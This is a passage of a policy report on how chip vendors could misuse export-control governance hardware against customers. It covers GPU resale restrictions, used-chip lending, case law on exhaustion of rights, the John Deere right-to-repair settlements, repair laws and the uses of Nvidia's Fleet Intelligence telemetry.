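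Nvidia's enterprise software licence already covers export law and commercial permission in separate clauses. One requires customers to follow export and sanctions law and lists prohibited countries, users and uses. Another forbids customers to transfer their agreement or their rights without signed permission from Nvidia, and sets no criteria for Nvidia's decision. If Nvidia deleted the second clause, a sale to a sanctioned buyer would still break the first. Export control therefore doesn't depend on the second clause, though that clause may have other good uses, such as stopping a customer from passing on its debts.

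A vendor can also block a resale by delaying approval. At $3 an hour per GPU, leaving 800 GPUs idle for 30 days costs about $1.7 million in rental income, and the buyer may order new ones instead. Some delay is unavoidable, since investigating a newly formed company takes longer than looking up a well-known bank. Export rules also change, so a sale into Malaysia may now need a US licence that it wouldn't have needed in October 2026. Delay is suspicious when approved buyers of used chips wait much longer than similar buyers of new ones, because the export risk is much the same.

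### What a second owner gets from Nvidia

Nvidia's terms don't generally stop a second owner from using a data-centre GPU. Its general driver licence, dated February 2025, covers GPUs that Nvidia sold "directly or indirectly" and lets users install the driver on infrastructure they own or lease. The first owner can't transfer their driver licence, but nothing in the terms prevents the new owner from downloading the driver and accepting their own licence. Nvidia is therefore much more permissive than Cisco with the software a chip needs to run.

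The DGX terms end all services when the machine passes to another party. Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support* has the same rule for its service, but Nvidia's support guide says only that entitlements "may be terminated" on transfer. For Nvidia-certified servers from other makers, Nvidia refers hardware problems to the supplier, so a second owner's support may depend more on Dell or Supermicro than on Nvidia.

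The evidence from warranties is weaker. Nvidia's US warranty for the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, covers only the original owner and becomes void on transfer, but this does not show that every H100 has the same terms. Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* (2025) also requires buyers from its online shop to declare that they are purchasing for their own use and "not for resale". That clause seems aimed at traders who buy scarce products to resell immediately. It applies to purchases through the site, whereas most data-centre chips reach operators through server makers.

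The uncertainty worth the most money is whether the AI Enterprise subscription that comes with some GPUs transfers on resale. Nvidia lets the customer activate it with the card's serial number, which suggests that it could, but the licensing guide doesn't mention resale and the enterprise licence forbids transfers without permission. A three-year subscription costs $13,500 at list price, so a buyer of a two-year-old H100 NVL who plans to use the software should ask Nvidia in writing whether the remaining three years come with the card, or else bid as though they don't.

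Refusing to support a used machine reduces its resale value, but it is not commercial misuse as defined here, because Nvidia isn't relying on a public rule and the machine still works. Nvidia could reduce resale value much further with a future operating licence that, like its support contracts, ended when the chip changed hands.

### The used chip market and the loans that rely on it

Nobody has a reliable public record of what used AI chips sell for. Philpot, in *Used GPUs for AI*, reports that used H100s reached $50,000 during the shortage of mid-2024, above the retail price of $25,000 to $40,000, and then fell sharply. HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* puts H100-class chips at $15,000 to $20,000. But Barkr (2026), which compiles a resale index and has a commercial interest in the market, found that used GPU prices rose 18 per cent between July 2024 and March 2026, after allowing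 for differences between models. The index covers more than the H100, so both accounts could be right. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns that its figures aren't observed transactions, and the same caution probably applies to most of the other figures here.

Forecasts have changed just as quickly. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that each new generation, arriving every 12 to 18 months, reduces what buyers will pay for older chips. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Six months earlier, most observers had expected rental prices to keep falling steeply.

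Lenders have a lot of money at stake in these prices. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, raised $2.3 billion of debt secured on Nvidia chips in August 2023 and announced a further $7.5 billion facility in May 2024. Lenders also rely on income from customer contracts, but if a borrower and its customers both fail, the lender needs to be able to sell the chips or rent them out.

A restriction on transfer can therefore hurt an operator that never intends to sell. Suppose a neocloud owns 10,000 GPUs that would fetch $15,000 each, and a bank will lend 60 per cent of their resale value:

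10,000 × $15,000 × 0.6 = $90 million

If the vendor charges each new owner $3,000 to register a GPU, buyers will offer only $12,000 per GPU, and the same bank will lend the neocloud $72 million. The neocloud can borrow $18 million less as soon as the bank learns of the fee. If the vendor can refuse registration altogether, the bank has to guess how often the vendor will refuse registration requests.

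Cisco's policy gives a finance company no rights under the software licence. If the company repossesses equipment after a default, the next user must pay the licence fee, but a customer that buys the equipment at the end of its lease keeps the licence at no extra charge. A bank that lends against AI chips would want the vendor's written consent to a transfer before making the loan.

Lenders might welcome some functions of governance hardware. A location report would help a bank find its collateral, and a registry could stop a borrower from pledging the same chip twice. These benefits depend on whether the bank can take over the registration when the borrower defaults.

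### What courts allow a seller to stop

In the United States, a company can't use patents to control a product after selling it. In the leading case, *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark had sold some toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empties, refilled them and sold them, and Lexmark sued for patent infringement. The Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark, holding that a sale exhausts the seller's patent rights in that item, whatever restrictions the seller tries to attach and even if the sale is abroad.

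Lexmark could still have sued its own customers for breaking their contracts. But few companies want to sue customers over empty cartridges, and the refillers had made no contract with Lexmark. Similarly, a second owner of a GPU would often have no contract with the chip vendor.

Resellers have weaker rights over software because companies usually license it instead of selling it. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), Timothy Vernor bought used copies of AutoCAD, a design program, from an architecture firm and offered them on eBay. US copyright law lets the owner of a copy resell it. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the architects had never owned their copies, because Autodesk called the transaction a licence, significantly restricted transfers and imposed notable limits on use. Vernor therefore had no right to resell them. Other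 appeals courts don't have to follow the ruling, but it helps explain why Cisco can sell a switch outright and still charge the next owner for its software.

The EU's highest court reached nearly the opposite result in *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012). Oracle let customers download its software and use it indefinitely for a single fee, under a licence that banned transfers. The court treated this as a sale, so Oracle couldn't prevent resale. A customer who resold the software had to make its own copy unusable, and couldn't split a group licence to sell the unneeded part. Cisco's European exception closely matches the ruling, including the requirement for a perpetual licence. The ruling doesn't give customers the same right to resell a subscription, so a vendor could avoid it by issuing licences that expire. EU law also limits exhaustion to goods first sold within the European Economic Area, which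 would leave the German buyer of GPUs from India less protected.

A technical lock can give a vendor the control over resale that Lexmark failed to win in court. Exhaustion takes away the vendor's right to sue for patent infringement, but it doesn't oblige the vendor to sign firmware, renew a licence or register a new owner. Suppose a company in Ohio sells an Nvidia GPU to one in Texas. Nvidia couldn't sue the Texas company for patent infringement. But if the GPU needed a new operating licence every month and Nvidia issued them only to first owners, the GPU would stop working. The Texas company would then have to sue Nvidia without a contract to rely on, and it couldn't use the GPU in the meantime.

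Lexmark also put a microchip in its discounted cartridges to prevent reuse, but the refillers found ways around it. A modern root of trust would be much harder to defeat, and anyone who tried might also face legal risk under laws against breaking digital locks.

### When blocking resale pays

A vendor may gain or lose by closing the used market. The economist Michael Waldman showed in *Eliminating the Market for Secondhand Goods* (1997) that a company might want to close it because used goods are a cheaper substitute and so limit what it can charge for new ones. One way to do this is to lease the goods and take them back. But buyers also pay more for something they can resell. Igal Hendel and Alessandro Lizzeri found in *Interfering with Secondary Markets* (1999) that a monopolist generally does better with a second-hand market than without one, though it may still want some control over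 it.

In a simple illustration, a used chip would fetch $9,000 and each new sale earns the vendor a margin of $21,000. If the vendor announces in advance that nobody can resell the chip, buyers will pay $9,000 less for it. The vendor gets that money back only if enough people who would have bought used chips buy new ones instead. If *s* is the share who do, the lock pays when:

*s* × $21,000 > $9,000, or *s* > 43 per cent

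If the vendor imposes a lock after purchase, it has already collected the full price, including the $9,000 that buyers paid for the chance to resell. The table shows the vendor's gain or loss for every 100 used sales it blocks.

| Blocked sales that become new sales | Lock announced before purchase | Lock imposed after purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −$690,000 | +$210,000 |
| 30 | −$270,000 | +$630,000 |
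| 43 | +$3,000 | +$903,000 |
| 60 | +$360,000 | +$1,260,000 |

On chips already sold, the vendor gains from even one extra new sale, while the owners lose $900,000 of resale value in every row. A transfer fee also benefits the vendor mainly on chips already sold. A vendor that adds a $2,000 fee after the sale keeps the $2,000, but if it announces the fee in advance, buyers take it off the price they will pay, and the vendor gains little or nothing.

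The 43 per cent threshold depends on the vendor earning $21,000 on each new chip after any discount for the lock. If buyers of the extra new chips also demand $9,000 off, the vendor earns only $12,000 on each, and the threshold rises to 75 per cent. Differences in borrowing costs can lower it. If resale is four years off and the buyer discounts future money at 12 per cent a year but the vendor at 5 per cent, the threshold falls to 33 per cent, because in today's money the buyer gives up about $5,700 and the vendor gains about $17,300 from each extra sale.

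Many buyers of used chips can't afford new ones, and others would rent from a cloud company or buy from AMD. A share above 43 per cent therefore seems unlikely in normal times. HOBI's higher resale values would make an announced lock even less attractive. At $15,000 for a used chip, the threshold is 71 per cent.

During a shortage, buyers who are desperate for chips may accept a resale lock without demanding a discount, which makes the lock cheaper for the vendor to impose. But a vendor that can already sell every chip it makes gains no new sales by blocking used ones. The temptation should be strongest when a shortage ends and the vendor has unsold new chips competing with large numbers of old ones.

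Reputation is the main economic restraint on a vendor that blocks resale after selling its chips. If it blocks 100 resales and 30 of the would-be buyers buy new chips instead, the vendor gains $630,000. But if later customers expect the same treatment and pay $9,000 less per chip, the vendor loses that gain over its next 70 sales. A public rule could weaken this restraint, because a vendor that added a resale block in a firmware update and described it as export compliance might persuade customers to blame the government, and keep charging full price for the next generation.

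## Blocking independent repair

Repairs, like transfers of a chip, can depend on the vendor's approval. Even a replacement part with no defects may not work until someone with the vendor's software or signing key registers it. If only the vendor or its dealers can register parts, the vendor can charge more for repairs and sell more of its own parts. The best evidence that this happens comes from tractors.

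### How a repair fails when the new part works

With parts pairing, a machine's software checks a part's serial number against the number in the machine's records. If a technician replaces a faulty control board with an identical one from a scrapped machine, the numbers won't match, and the machine may reject the board, turn off some functions or show a persistent warning. The technician then needs a tool that can write the new number into the records. Pairing deters theft by making stolen parts harder to sell, but it also makes legitimately salvaged parts harder to sell.

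Other replacement parts, such as sensors, need calibration because two units of the same model rarely give exactly the same readings. The calibration routine may exist only in the vendor's diagnostic software. A blank replacement board needs firmware, which the vendor may withhold or supply only for one named machine.

Governance hardware adds another way for a repair to fail. If the old board contained the root of trust, the new board has a different private key, and a verifier configured for the old identity will reject the server even though it works. Some of Nvidia's own repaired GPUs failed attestation for a related reason.

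### What an operator can replace in an AI server

Most of what breaks in an eight-GPU server comes out without soldering.

| Part | How it comes out | What could still block the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fans, power supplies and drives | Slides or unplugs | Usually nothing, unless the firmware rejects other makers' parts |
| Network card | Unplugs | Missing firmware, or a check that trusts only one maker's certificates |
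| Main processor | Lifts out of a socket | A fuse lock such as the one on Dell's AMD processors |
| Motherboard or management controller | Needs a trained technician | A new root of trust, and licences that belong to the old board |
| GPU | Unplugs as a card, or unbolts from a baseboard that holds eight | Any register that links the old GPU to this server |
| Memory inside the GPU package | Hardly any workshop can replace it | New measurements that only Nvidia can approve |

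An operator that swaps in a genuine used GPU should pass Nvidia's attestation, because the GPU has its own certificate. Nvidia isn't known to pair GPUs with particular servers. Repairing the GPU itself depends more on Nvidia than swapping it does.

Contracts determine who does most repairs. According to the Reuters story *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), Nvidia usually replaces defective GPUs under a warranty that normally lasts three years. A company spokesperson said that only Nvidia and its authorised partners could provide the service customers need. Customers with a Dell or Supermicro server normally go to that company first. Once the warranty ends, they can buy another GPU or look for a workshop that repairs circuit boards.

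### How Deere kept repairs with its dealers

Deere & Company makes John Deere tractors and combine harvesters. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, sued the company for restricting repairs. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the restriction worked. A large tractor can contain more than 20 electronic control units, small computers that each run one function. Anyone who replaced a unit, or certain sensors and valves attached to it, had to install a customised "payload file" from Deere's server. Only a program called Full-Function Service ADVISOR could do that, and Deere licensed it only to its dealers.

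Owners and independent mechanics could buy a weaker version for $3,160 in the first year. It couldn't install payload files or access Deere's database of known faults and solutions. One Deere employee wrote that the price would put off nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available".

Dealers' technicians couldn't alter a payload file or see its source code either. Giving independent mechanics the same program would therefore have revealed no more of Deere's secrets than giving it to dealers did, which weakens the argument that Deere had to keep the program private to protect its code.

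The lock also brought dealers work that didn't need their software. According to the complaint, only a dealer could resolve 2,958 fault codes across 14 families of equipment, and only 185 of those codes came with a message telling the owner to call a dealer. A farmer could pay an independent mechanic to investigate and then also have to pay a dealer, so it was often safer to start with the dealer. Dealers mostly fit Deere's own parts, which cost more than generic ones. A Deere executive said that when a machine comes into the shop, "we can control the parts going on the machine".

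Deere's use of environmental law is the part of the case most relevant to governance hardware. The company argued that open repair tools would let people tamper with emission controls. According to the complaint, Deere employees acknowledged Environmental Protection Agency guidance that owners and independent shops should get any tools dealers had for servicing those controls. A dealer called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". If the FTC was right, Deere used a public rule to defend a restriction that the rule didn't require. That nearly fits the definition of commercial misuse used here, and fits it much better than Nvidia's mining limiter or Cisco's licence fees do.

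These are allegations, and the FTC chose the quotations. Deere called the lawsuit baseless and denied distributing its tools anticompetitively (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*). It also argued that it couldn't monopolise repair services because it doesn't provide them directly. The case settled before any court decided who was right.

### The Deere settlements in December 2026

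The FTC had voted 3–2 to sue, but Ferguson (2026), who voted against and now chairs the agency, says he objected on procedural grounds because the lawsuit interrupted settlement talks. On 8 July 2026, the FTC and five states announced a settlement. For ten years, Deere must offer owners and independent shops repair resources equivalent to those its dealers have, on fair and reasonable terms. The FTC says these include software for pairing new electronic parts. Once more than half of Deere's US dealers have a new repair tool, Deere must also offer it to owners and independent shops if it is similar to existing tools or reasonably necessary for repairs. The order takes effect when a federal judge signs it, and it is unclear whether he has.

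Deere must also let others restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. If an AI chip slowed down after a failed location check and only the vendor could clear the fault, its operator would be in a similar position to a machine owner who had to rely on Deere for a restart.

Farmers had brought their own lawsuits in 2022. Deere agreed to pay $99 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a court gave preliminary approval on 18 May 2026, according to DTN's *Deere Planned Settlement Clears Hurdle* (2026). According to a court document quoted in Tsai's *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026), farmers would recover 26 to 53 per cent of what they were overcharged, compared with a more typical 5 to 15 per cent. If those percentages refer to the whole fund, farmers were overcharged by about $190 million to $380 million in total.

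Farmers will receive much less than the full $99 million. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026), by a group that campaigns against concentration in farming, notes that lawyers may take up to $45 million in fees and $6 million in expenses. That leaves:

$99 million − $45 million − $6 million = $48 million

This comes to less than $240 for each of the more than 200,000 class members before administrative costs, although those who claim will get more if others don't. Payments depend on hours of dealer labour, so farmers who overpaid for parts get nothing extra for that.

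Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer, asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the John Deere settlement because he had found missing invoices and duplicate records in the claims data. The court scheduled a hearing for 4 December, according to *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Jamie Martin, 2026). The hearing on whether the settlement is fair is due on 19 January 2027, according to News From The States.

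Access to repair tools may not change behaviour quickly. Wired, also quoted by Tsai, reported in September that Deere's newer self-repair service had about 1,000 daily users a year after launch. That is a small number next to the 1.8 million pieces of Deere farm equipment the FTC counted in the United States, but most equipment doesn't need a repair on any given day, so it doesn't prove that farmers have rejected the service. Still, it suggests that an AI chip vendor could open its repair tools and keep most of the repair business for some time.

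### The security and safety arguments

In May 2021 the FTC sent Congress *Nixing the Fix*, a report on repair restrictions based on a public workshop, written comments and the agency's own research. Manufacturers had defended the restrictions by telling the agency that independent repair could injure people, expose customers' data and open security holes. The report found "scant evidence" for their justifications. It found no empirical evidence that independent shops were more or less likely than authorised ones to compromise or misuse data on customers' devices.

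The report did not find every restriction unjustified. A badly fitted lithium battery, for example, can catch fire. But the FTC thought independent repairers with the right parts and instructions could manage many of these risks, which makes withholding the instructions a poor safety measure.

*Nixing the Fix* is good evidence against a vendor's claim that independent technicians can't safely replace a power supply or a GPU, but much weaker evidence about governance hardware. The report dealt mainly with consumer products such as phones and cars, whose owners usually want the security functions to work. An export control has to work even when the owner is a smuggler who would pay a technician to defeat it.

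### Whether repair laws reach data centres

Most repair laws protect people with phones and laptops, and their coverage of AI servers is patchy.

| Law | Main benefit for repairers | Reach over AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 2024 | Bans parts pairing that blocks or degrades a working replacement part | Practically none, because it covers equipment generally used by households |
| Colorado, 2024 | Access to parts, tools, firmware and manuals, with a similar limit on parts pairing | Probably good, because it covers business equipment too |
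| New York, 2022 | Access to parts, tools and manuals | Practically none, because it excludes equipment sold only under business or government contracts |
| EU server regulation, 2019 | Firmware updates, and designs that allow people to remove the main parts | Good for ordinary servers, but it doesn't cover pairing or attestation |

The EU rule requires server makers to keep security updates available for free for at least eight years after they sell the last unit of a model, and lets them charge a fair price for other firmware. This removes one of the obstacles above for operators of old servers. But a maker can publish its firmware and still refuse to register a new board, so the rule wouldn't help an operator whose server failed attestation after a repair.

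Colorado's law is therefore the most important of these for data centres, and manufacturers tried to narrow it in 2026. The bill, *Concerning Exempting Critical Infrastructure from the "Consumer Repair Bill of Rights Act"* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), would have exempted "information technology equipment that is intended for use in critical infrastructure". It used a federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems so vital that their loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. The bill didn't specify whose intention counted, so a company that sold the same server to a power station and a video game studio could have tried to claim the exemption for both.

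The Consumer Technology Association, whose members include manufacturers covered by the law, strongly supported the bill. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that the definition was too broad and would substantially weaken the existing law. iFixit warned that other states might copy the exemption (*A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole in the Nation's Strongest Right to Repair Law*).

The state Senate passed the bill by 22 votes to 13 on 16 April, after an amendment that let the attorney general review claims for the exemption. The attorney general would have considered whether the equipment was meant for critical infrastructure and whether the seller supplied it under business or government contracts instead of through shops. The second test would have excluded most consumer products from the exemption, but almost no AI servers. On 27 April a House committee rejected the bill by 7 votes to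 4, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026).

US copyright law, by contrast, can hinder repair. Section 1201 makes it illegal to bypass a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including firmware. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, and the 2024 set allows people to bypass locks to repair consumer devices, vehicles, medical equipment and, for the first time, some commercial food machines such as ice cream makers. Repair advocates, supported by the FTC and the Justice Department, had asked for a much wider exemption that included business computer equipment, but the Librarian didn't grant it. An operator that bypassed a lock to repair its own AI server would therefore face more legal risk than one that did so to repair a commercial ice cream maker.

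A wider exemption would be of limited help. The exemptions let people bypass a lock but don't generally let companies sell the tools for doing so, and few operators could write such tools themselves. An exemption also doesn't supply the vendor's signature, so a technician could legally bypass a check inside the server and still be unable to make a remote verifier accept the new board.

### Why export control might need limits on repair

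A repair gives someone a legitimate reason to open a server, remove its parts and change its records. A smuggler in Malaysia could send 100 registered GPUs to Shenzhen, report them as broken and ask to register 100 replacements. If the registry accepted the report, it would drop the smuggled GPUs from its records. A dishonest workshop could also try to move a root of trust into a decoy computer that answers location checks. Tamper evidence, such as a seal or a sensor that records when somebody opens the case, is useful only if it can still reveal tampering after an honest technician has opened the case.

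Repair also keeps smuggled chips running. In July 2025 Reuters found about a dozen small companies in China repairing advanced Nvidia chips, mainly the H100, which the United States had banned from sale there. One Shenzhen company repaired up to 500 AI chips a month, and another could handle 200. The first charged $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU and had a test room that could hold 256 servers. The companies' services included replacing broken parts and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory.

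At full capacity, these two companies alone could repair 8,400 chips a year. A regulator would have a good reason to keep spare parts and diagnostic tools away from them, and Nvidia already can't legally service restricted chips in China. Export control could justify refusing to supply a repairer because of its location or customers.

The same story is poor evidence for giving Nvidia a monopoly on repairs elsewhere, because the Shenzhen workshops were doing the work without its help. Nvidia's spokesperson said that using restricted products without approved support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically", which is hard to reconcile with a repair business that had grown quickly enough to need its own company. A rule that only authorised partners may repair GPUs would restrict a law-abiding workshop in Germany but have little effect on a workshop that already handles smuggled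 chips.

### Whether re-enrolment would be enough

A regulator could require a chip to be re-enrolled after repair instead of limiting who may repair it. CSET's certified third party could keep the register and follow this kind of procedure.

1. The operator reports the fault and the part's identity before anyone opens the server.
2. Any workshop that meets a published standard does the repair and signs a record of what it replaced.
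3. The third party collects the old part or watches someone destroy it, and revokes its certificate.
4. The repaired server answers a fresh attestation challenge and a location check.
5. The third party registers the new part and fits a new seal if the design uses one.

This would stop the smuggler's simplest trick, because they couldn't return a GPU that was in Shenzhen to the third party. But a dead GPU can't sign a challenge, so the smuggler could still send back a different broken one with a forged serial number, and an inspector would have to recognise the forgery. Nvidia would face the same problem if it ran the register, although it knows its chips better than anyone and might spot a forgery sooner.

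Re-enrolment works best when technicians replace a whole part. It is weaker when a workshop repairs the GPU's own circuit board, because attestation measures firmware and can't detect an extra component soldered to the board. A regulator could reasonably limit that work to workshops it has inspected. But an independent company could pass the inspection as well as a vendor's partner could, and the third party would have no reason to prefer either. A vendor that re-enrolled only its own partners' repairs would normally fail the test for commercial misuse, unless a rule itself required the vendor's supervision. That is possible under one option in Huizenga's June text if the vendor is the company responsible for the chips.

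Nvidia would still have some power under this arrangement, since only it can approve new measurements or sign firmware. The third party's register is of little use to an independent workshop unless Nvidia is also required to do both within a fixed time.

Delay alone could push operators towards the vendor's own repair service. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair. On that estimate, an operator with 10,000 GPUs would need 2,000 to 5,000 repairs a year. If re-enrolment kept each repaired GPU idle for a week, at $3 an hour, the operator would lose:

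2,000 × 168 × $3 = about $1 million a year

At 5,000 repairs, the loss would be about $2.5 million. A vendor that approved its own repairs in an hour and everyone else's in a week could charge nearly that much extra for a service contract without refusing any independent repairs.

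## What vendors can learn from customers' telemetry

A vendor that receives telemetry from a customer's chips may know when the chips will need repair or replacement, and how much the customer depends on them. The vendor can learn all this without restricting the chips. Nvidia already receives telemetry from more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs through Fleet Intelligence, the service that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use.

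### What Fleet Intelligence reads and sends

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads measurements from the server and its GPUs and sends them to a service that Nvidia hosts. The agent can't change the server's settings. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the fields and the reason for each, and Nvidia's *Configuration* gives the default timing.

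| Data | Examples | Default timing |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | GPU models and serial numbers, software versions, CPU model, disks, public and private IP addresses | Hourly |
| Telemetry | Utilisation, memory use, power, temperature, errors, traffic between GPUs | Every minute |
| Attestation | Signed measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings | Daily |

Nvidia says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which should exclude a tenant's prompts, code and AI models.

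The customer sees the results on a dashboard. Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes that period, according to its *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. At one reading a minute, a year of data contains 525,600 utilisation readings for each GPU. Because Nvidia runs the service, it could read this data too, unless it has designed the service to prevent that.

Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's code under an open-source licence. This lets an operator check what data leaves its servers, but not what Nvidia does with it afterwards. The agent can also save data to local files or send it to other compatible services, so CSET's certified third party could in principle collect the same data without Nvidia.

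Operators can switch off whole categories of data, including the utilisation and power readings. They can also turn off individual components, and one of Nvidia's sample configurations leaves out the component for detailed profiling.

Nvidia has announced one use of the data beyond serving the customer who sent it. It gathers anonymous information about faults from all the GPUs in the service to build models that predict failures. Customers could benefit a lot. If a fault affects one GPU in 10,000 each year, an operator with 1,000 GPUs will see it about once a decade, while Nvidia will see ten cases a year among 100,000 GPUs. But a large customer may still be identifiable without its name if it is the only one with a particular combination of hardware.

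### How Nvidia estimates location

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia's software could estimate the location of a customer's machines by timing messages between them and Nvidia's servers. The estimate would be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. TechInformed, citing the same Reuters report, says the software would estimate the country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure that timed pings in general are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

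The agent also reports the machine's public IP address, which usually reveals the country and the network provider. But an operator can route the agent's traffic through a proxy server, which may be somewhere else. The dashboard's "compute zones" don't prove location either, because customers assign machines to them.

Identity checks are weaker for older chips. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but its attestation covers only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. An H100 can sign an attestation report for confidential computing, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't request one. A dishonest operator could probably alter the open-source agent to report a false serial number for an H100.

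### From an optional service to a requirement

When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it said that using it was optional and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that an optional tool might do little to stop smugglers. Nvidia offered early access to the software under the name GPU Health and made it generally available as Fleet Intelligence in May 2026.

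Nvidia announced the requirement for non-US neoclouds on 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate. Bloomberg called the wider compliance programme a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc. The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to political pressure rather than carrying out a plan to study its customers.

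The figure of more than 100,000 GPUs dates from before the requirement takes effect, and Nvidia gave no total. The figure is probably a small share of the total, since Nvidia says its own cloud business, DGX Cloud, runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia also hasn't said when neoclouds must comply, which generations of GPU the requirement covers or what happens to companies that refuse. It is also unclear whether Nvidia will share data, other than in audits, with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

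The most important unknown for commercial misuse is whether neoclouds can still switch off the utilisation data. The hourly inventory, the daily attestation and a location check should be enough for BIS audits, which are Nvidia's stated purpose. Nvidia might have a good reason to ask for some activity data, because a GPU that passes attestation every day but never does any work could be a decoy. But a daily report that the GPU had done some work would probably be enough, and CSET's certified third party would have little reason to demand minute-by-minute figures.

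Enrolment could also become a problem. Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence* describes a survey and an application that Nvidia reviews before granting access. That is reasonable for an optional service, but once the service is compulsory, a slow review could delay a neocloud's purchase of GPUs unless Nvidia handles these applications differently.

### What the fields reveal about a business

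Nvidia designed most of these fields to help operators run their machines. The same fields would also be useful to a sales team.

| What the vendor could infer | Fields | Why the inference could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet size | GPU serial numbers and models | Some servers may not have the agent |
| Idle capacity | Utilisation and memory use | A tenant may pay for a GPU and leave it idle |
| Replacement dates | Error totals, memory repairs and temperatures | An operator may sell working GPUs early or keep unreliable ones |
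| Type of workload | Activity in different circuits, and traffic between GPUs | Training and inference use many of the same circuits |
| Other suppliers | CPU maker and disk models | Servers that contain only rival GPUs don't appear |

Nvidia would know from serial numbers which operator has each chip, even if a server maker or distributor sold it. Nvidia also sells data-centre CPUs, so it could use the CPU field to identify customers that still buy AMD's.

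Fault records can help predict when a customer will need new chips. Nvidia's documentation suggests using each GPU's running total of single-bit memory errors, which the GPU can correct, to decide which GPUs to retire first. If those totals rise across 300 of a customer's GPUs, the vendor could offer replacements before the customer asks anyone for a quote. The customer might welcome the warning but would lose some bargaining power if the vendor also knew how urgently it needed the chips.

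Nvidia's documentation also links activity in particular circuits to particular kinds of work. Integer activity in the tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic, is important for quantised inference, which means running a trained model with its numbers rounded to save computation. Half-precision activity can indicate training or inference, and double-precision activity is typical of scientific computing. Heavy traffic between GPUs suggests one job is using many of them. If 1,000 GPUs stay busy for three weeks, exchange a lot of data and then all stop on the same day, the vendor could reasonably guess that a large training run has ended.

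### How accurately telemetry identifies a workload

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that used an external probe to record the power draw of one Nvidia H200. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models absent from its training data. It scored 0.955 out of 1 on a measure that gives the three categories equal weight, so its accuracy didn't come just from recognising the most common category. Training was particularly easy to recognise from the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's weights.

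This accuracy doesn't carry over directly to Fleet Intelligence. The probe took 10 million readings a second, while Nvidia's agent sends data once a minute by default. Most of the useful signal lay below about 20,000 cycles a second, and readings a minute apart would miss nearly all of it. But the agent also reports tensor-core activity, which a power probe can't measure directly, and a vendor could study a customer for a year instead of five seconds.

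*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used data more like the vendor's. The researchers trained a classifier on GPU telemetry from 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads that involved no machine learning. The data included more than 1,400 labelled records and covered over 100 hours. The paper also cites a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud that found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference, which suggests that the two can also be distinguished outside a laboratory.

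More detailed measurements can add too much overhead to be practical. The same paper cites Xu and colleagues, who identified inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy from 24 hardware counters, but collecting the counters added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent overhead. If that refers to running time, a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours, and any customer would notice.

Identifying a particular model is probably harder than telling training from inference. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) gave researchers more than 17,000 GPU recordings for this kind of task, but the labelled data covered only ten neural-network models. A neocloud's tenants may run thousands of private models. Even if a vendor could tell that one of them was a language model, it wouldn't know what the tenant planned to sell.

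### What Nvidia's terms allow

It isn't clear which terms apply to Fleet Intelligence data. Nvidia has a general agreement for its cloud services, last modified in September 2025 (Nvidia, 2025), but a service can have its own terms that override it. The general agreement lets Nvidia use performance and usage data to "operate and improve the Cloud Service", and error logs to diagnose problems. It doesn't list sales or pricing among the purposes.

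The agreement's confidentiality clause gives customers some protection, because it lets each side use the other's confidential information only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the agreement. A neocloud's utilisation figures would very likely count as confidential, so a sales team that used them to set chip prices would probably breach the agreement. The general cap on damages, which could be as low as $100 for a free service, doesn't apply to most breaches of confidentiality.

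The duty of confidentiality, however, ends five years after disclosure. The permission to "improve the Cloud Service" could also be broader than it looks, because the agreement's definition of cloud offerings includes DGX Cloud. Nvidia might argue that it can use a neocloud's telemetry to improve a service that competes with that neocloud. A customer could reply that the clause covers only the service it signed up for, which seems the more natural reading.

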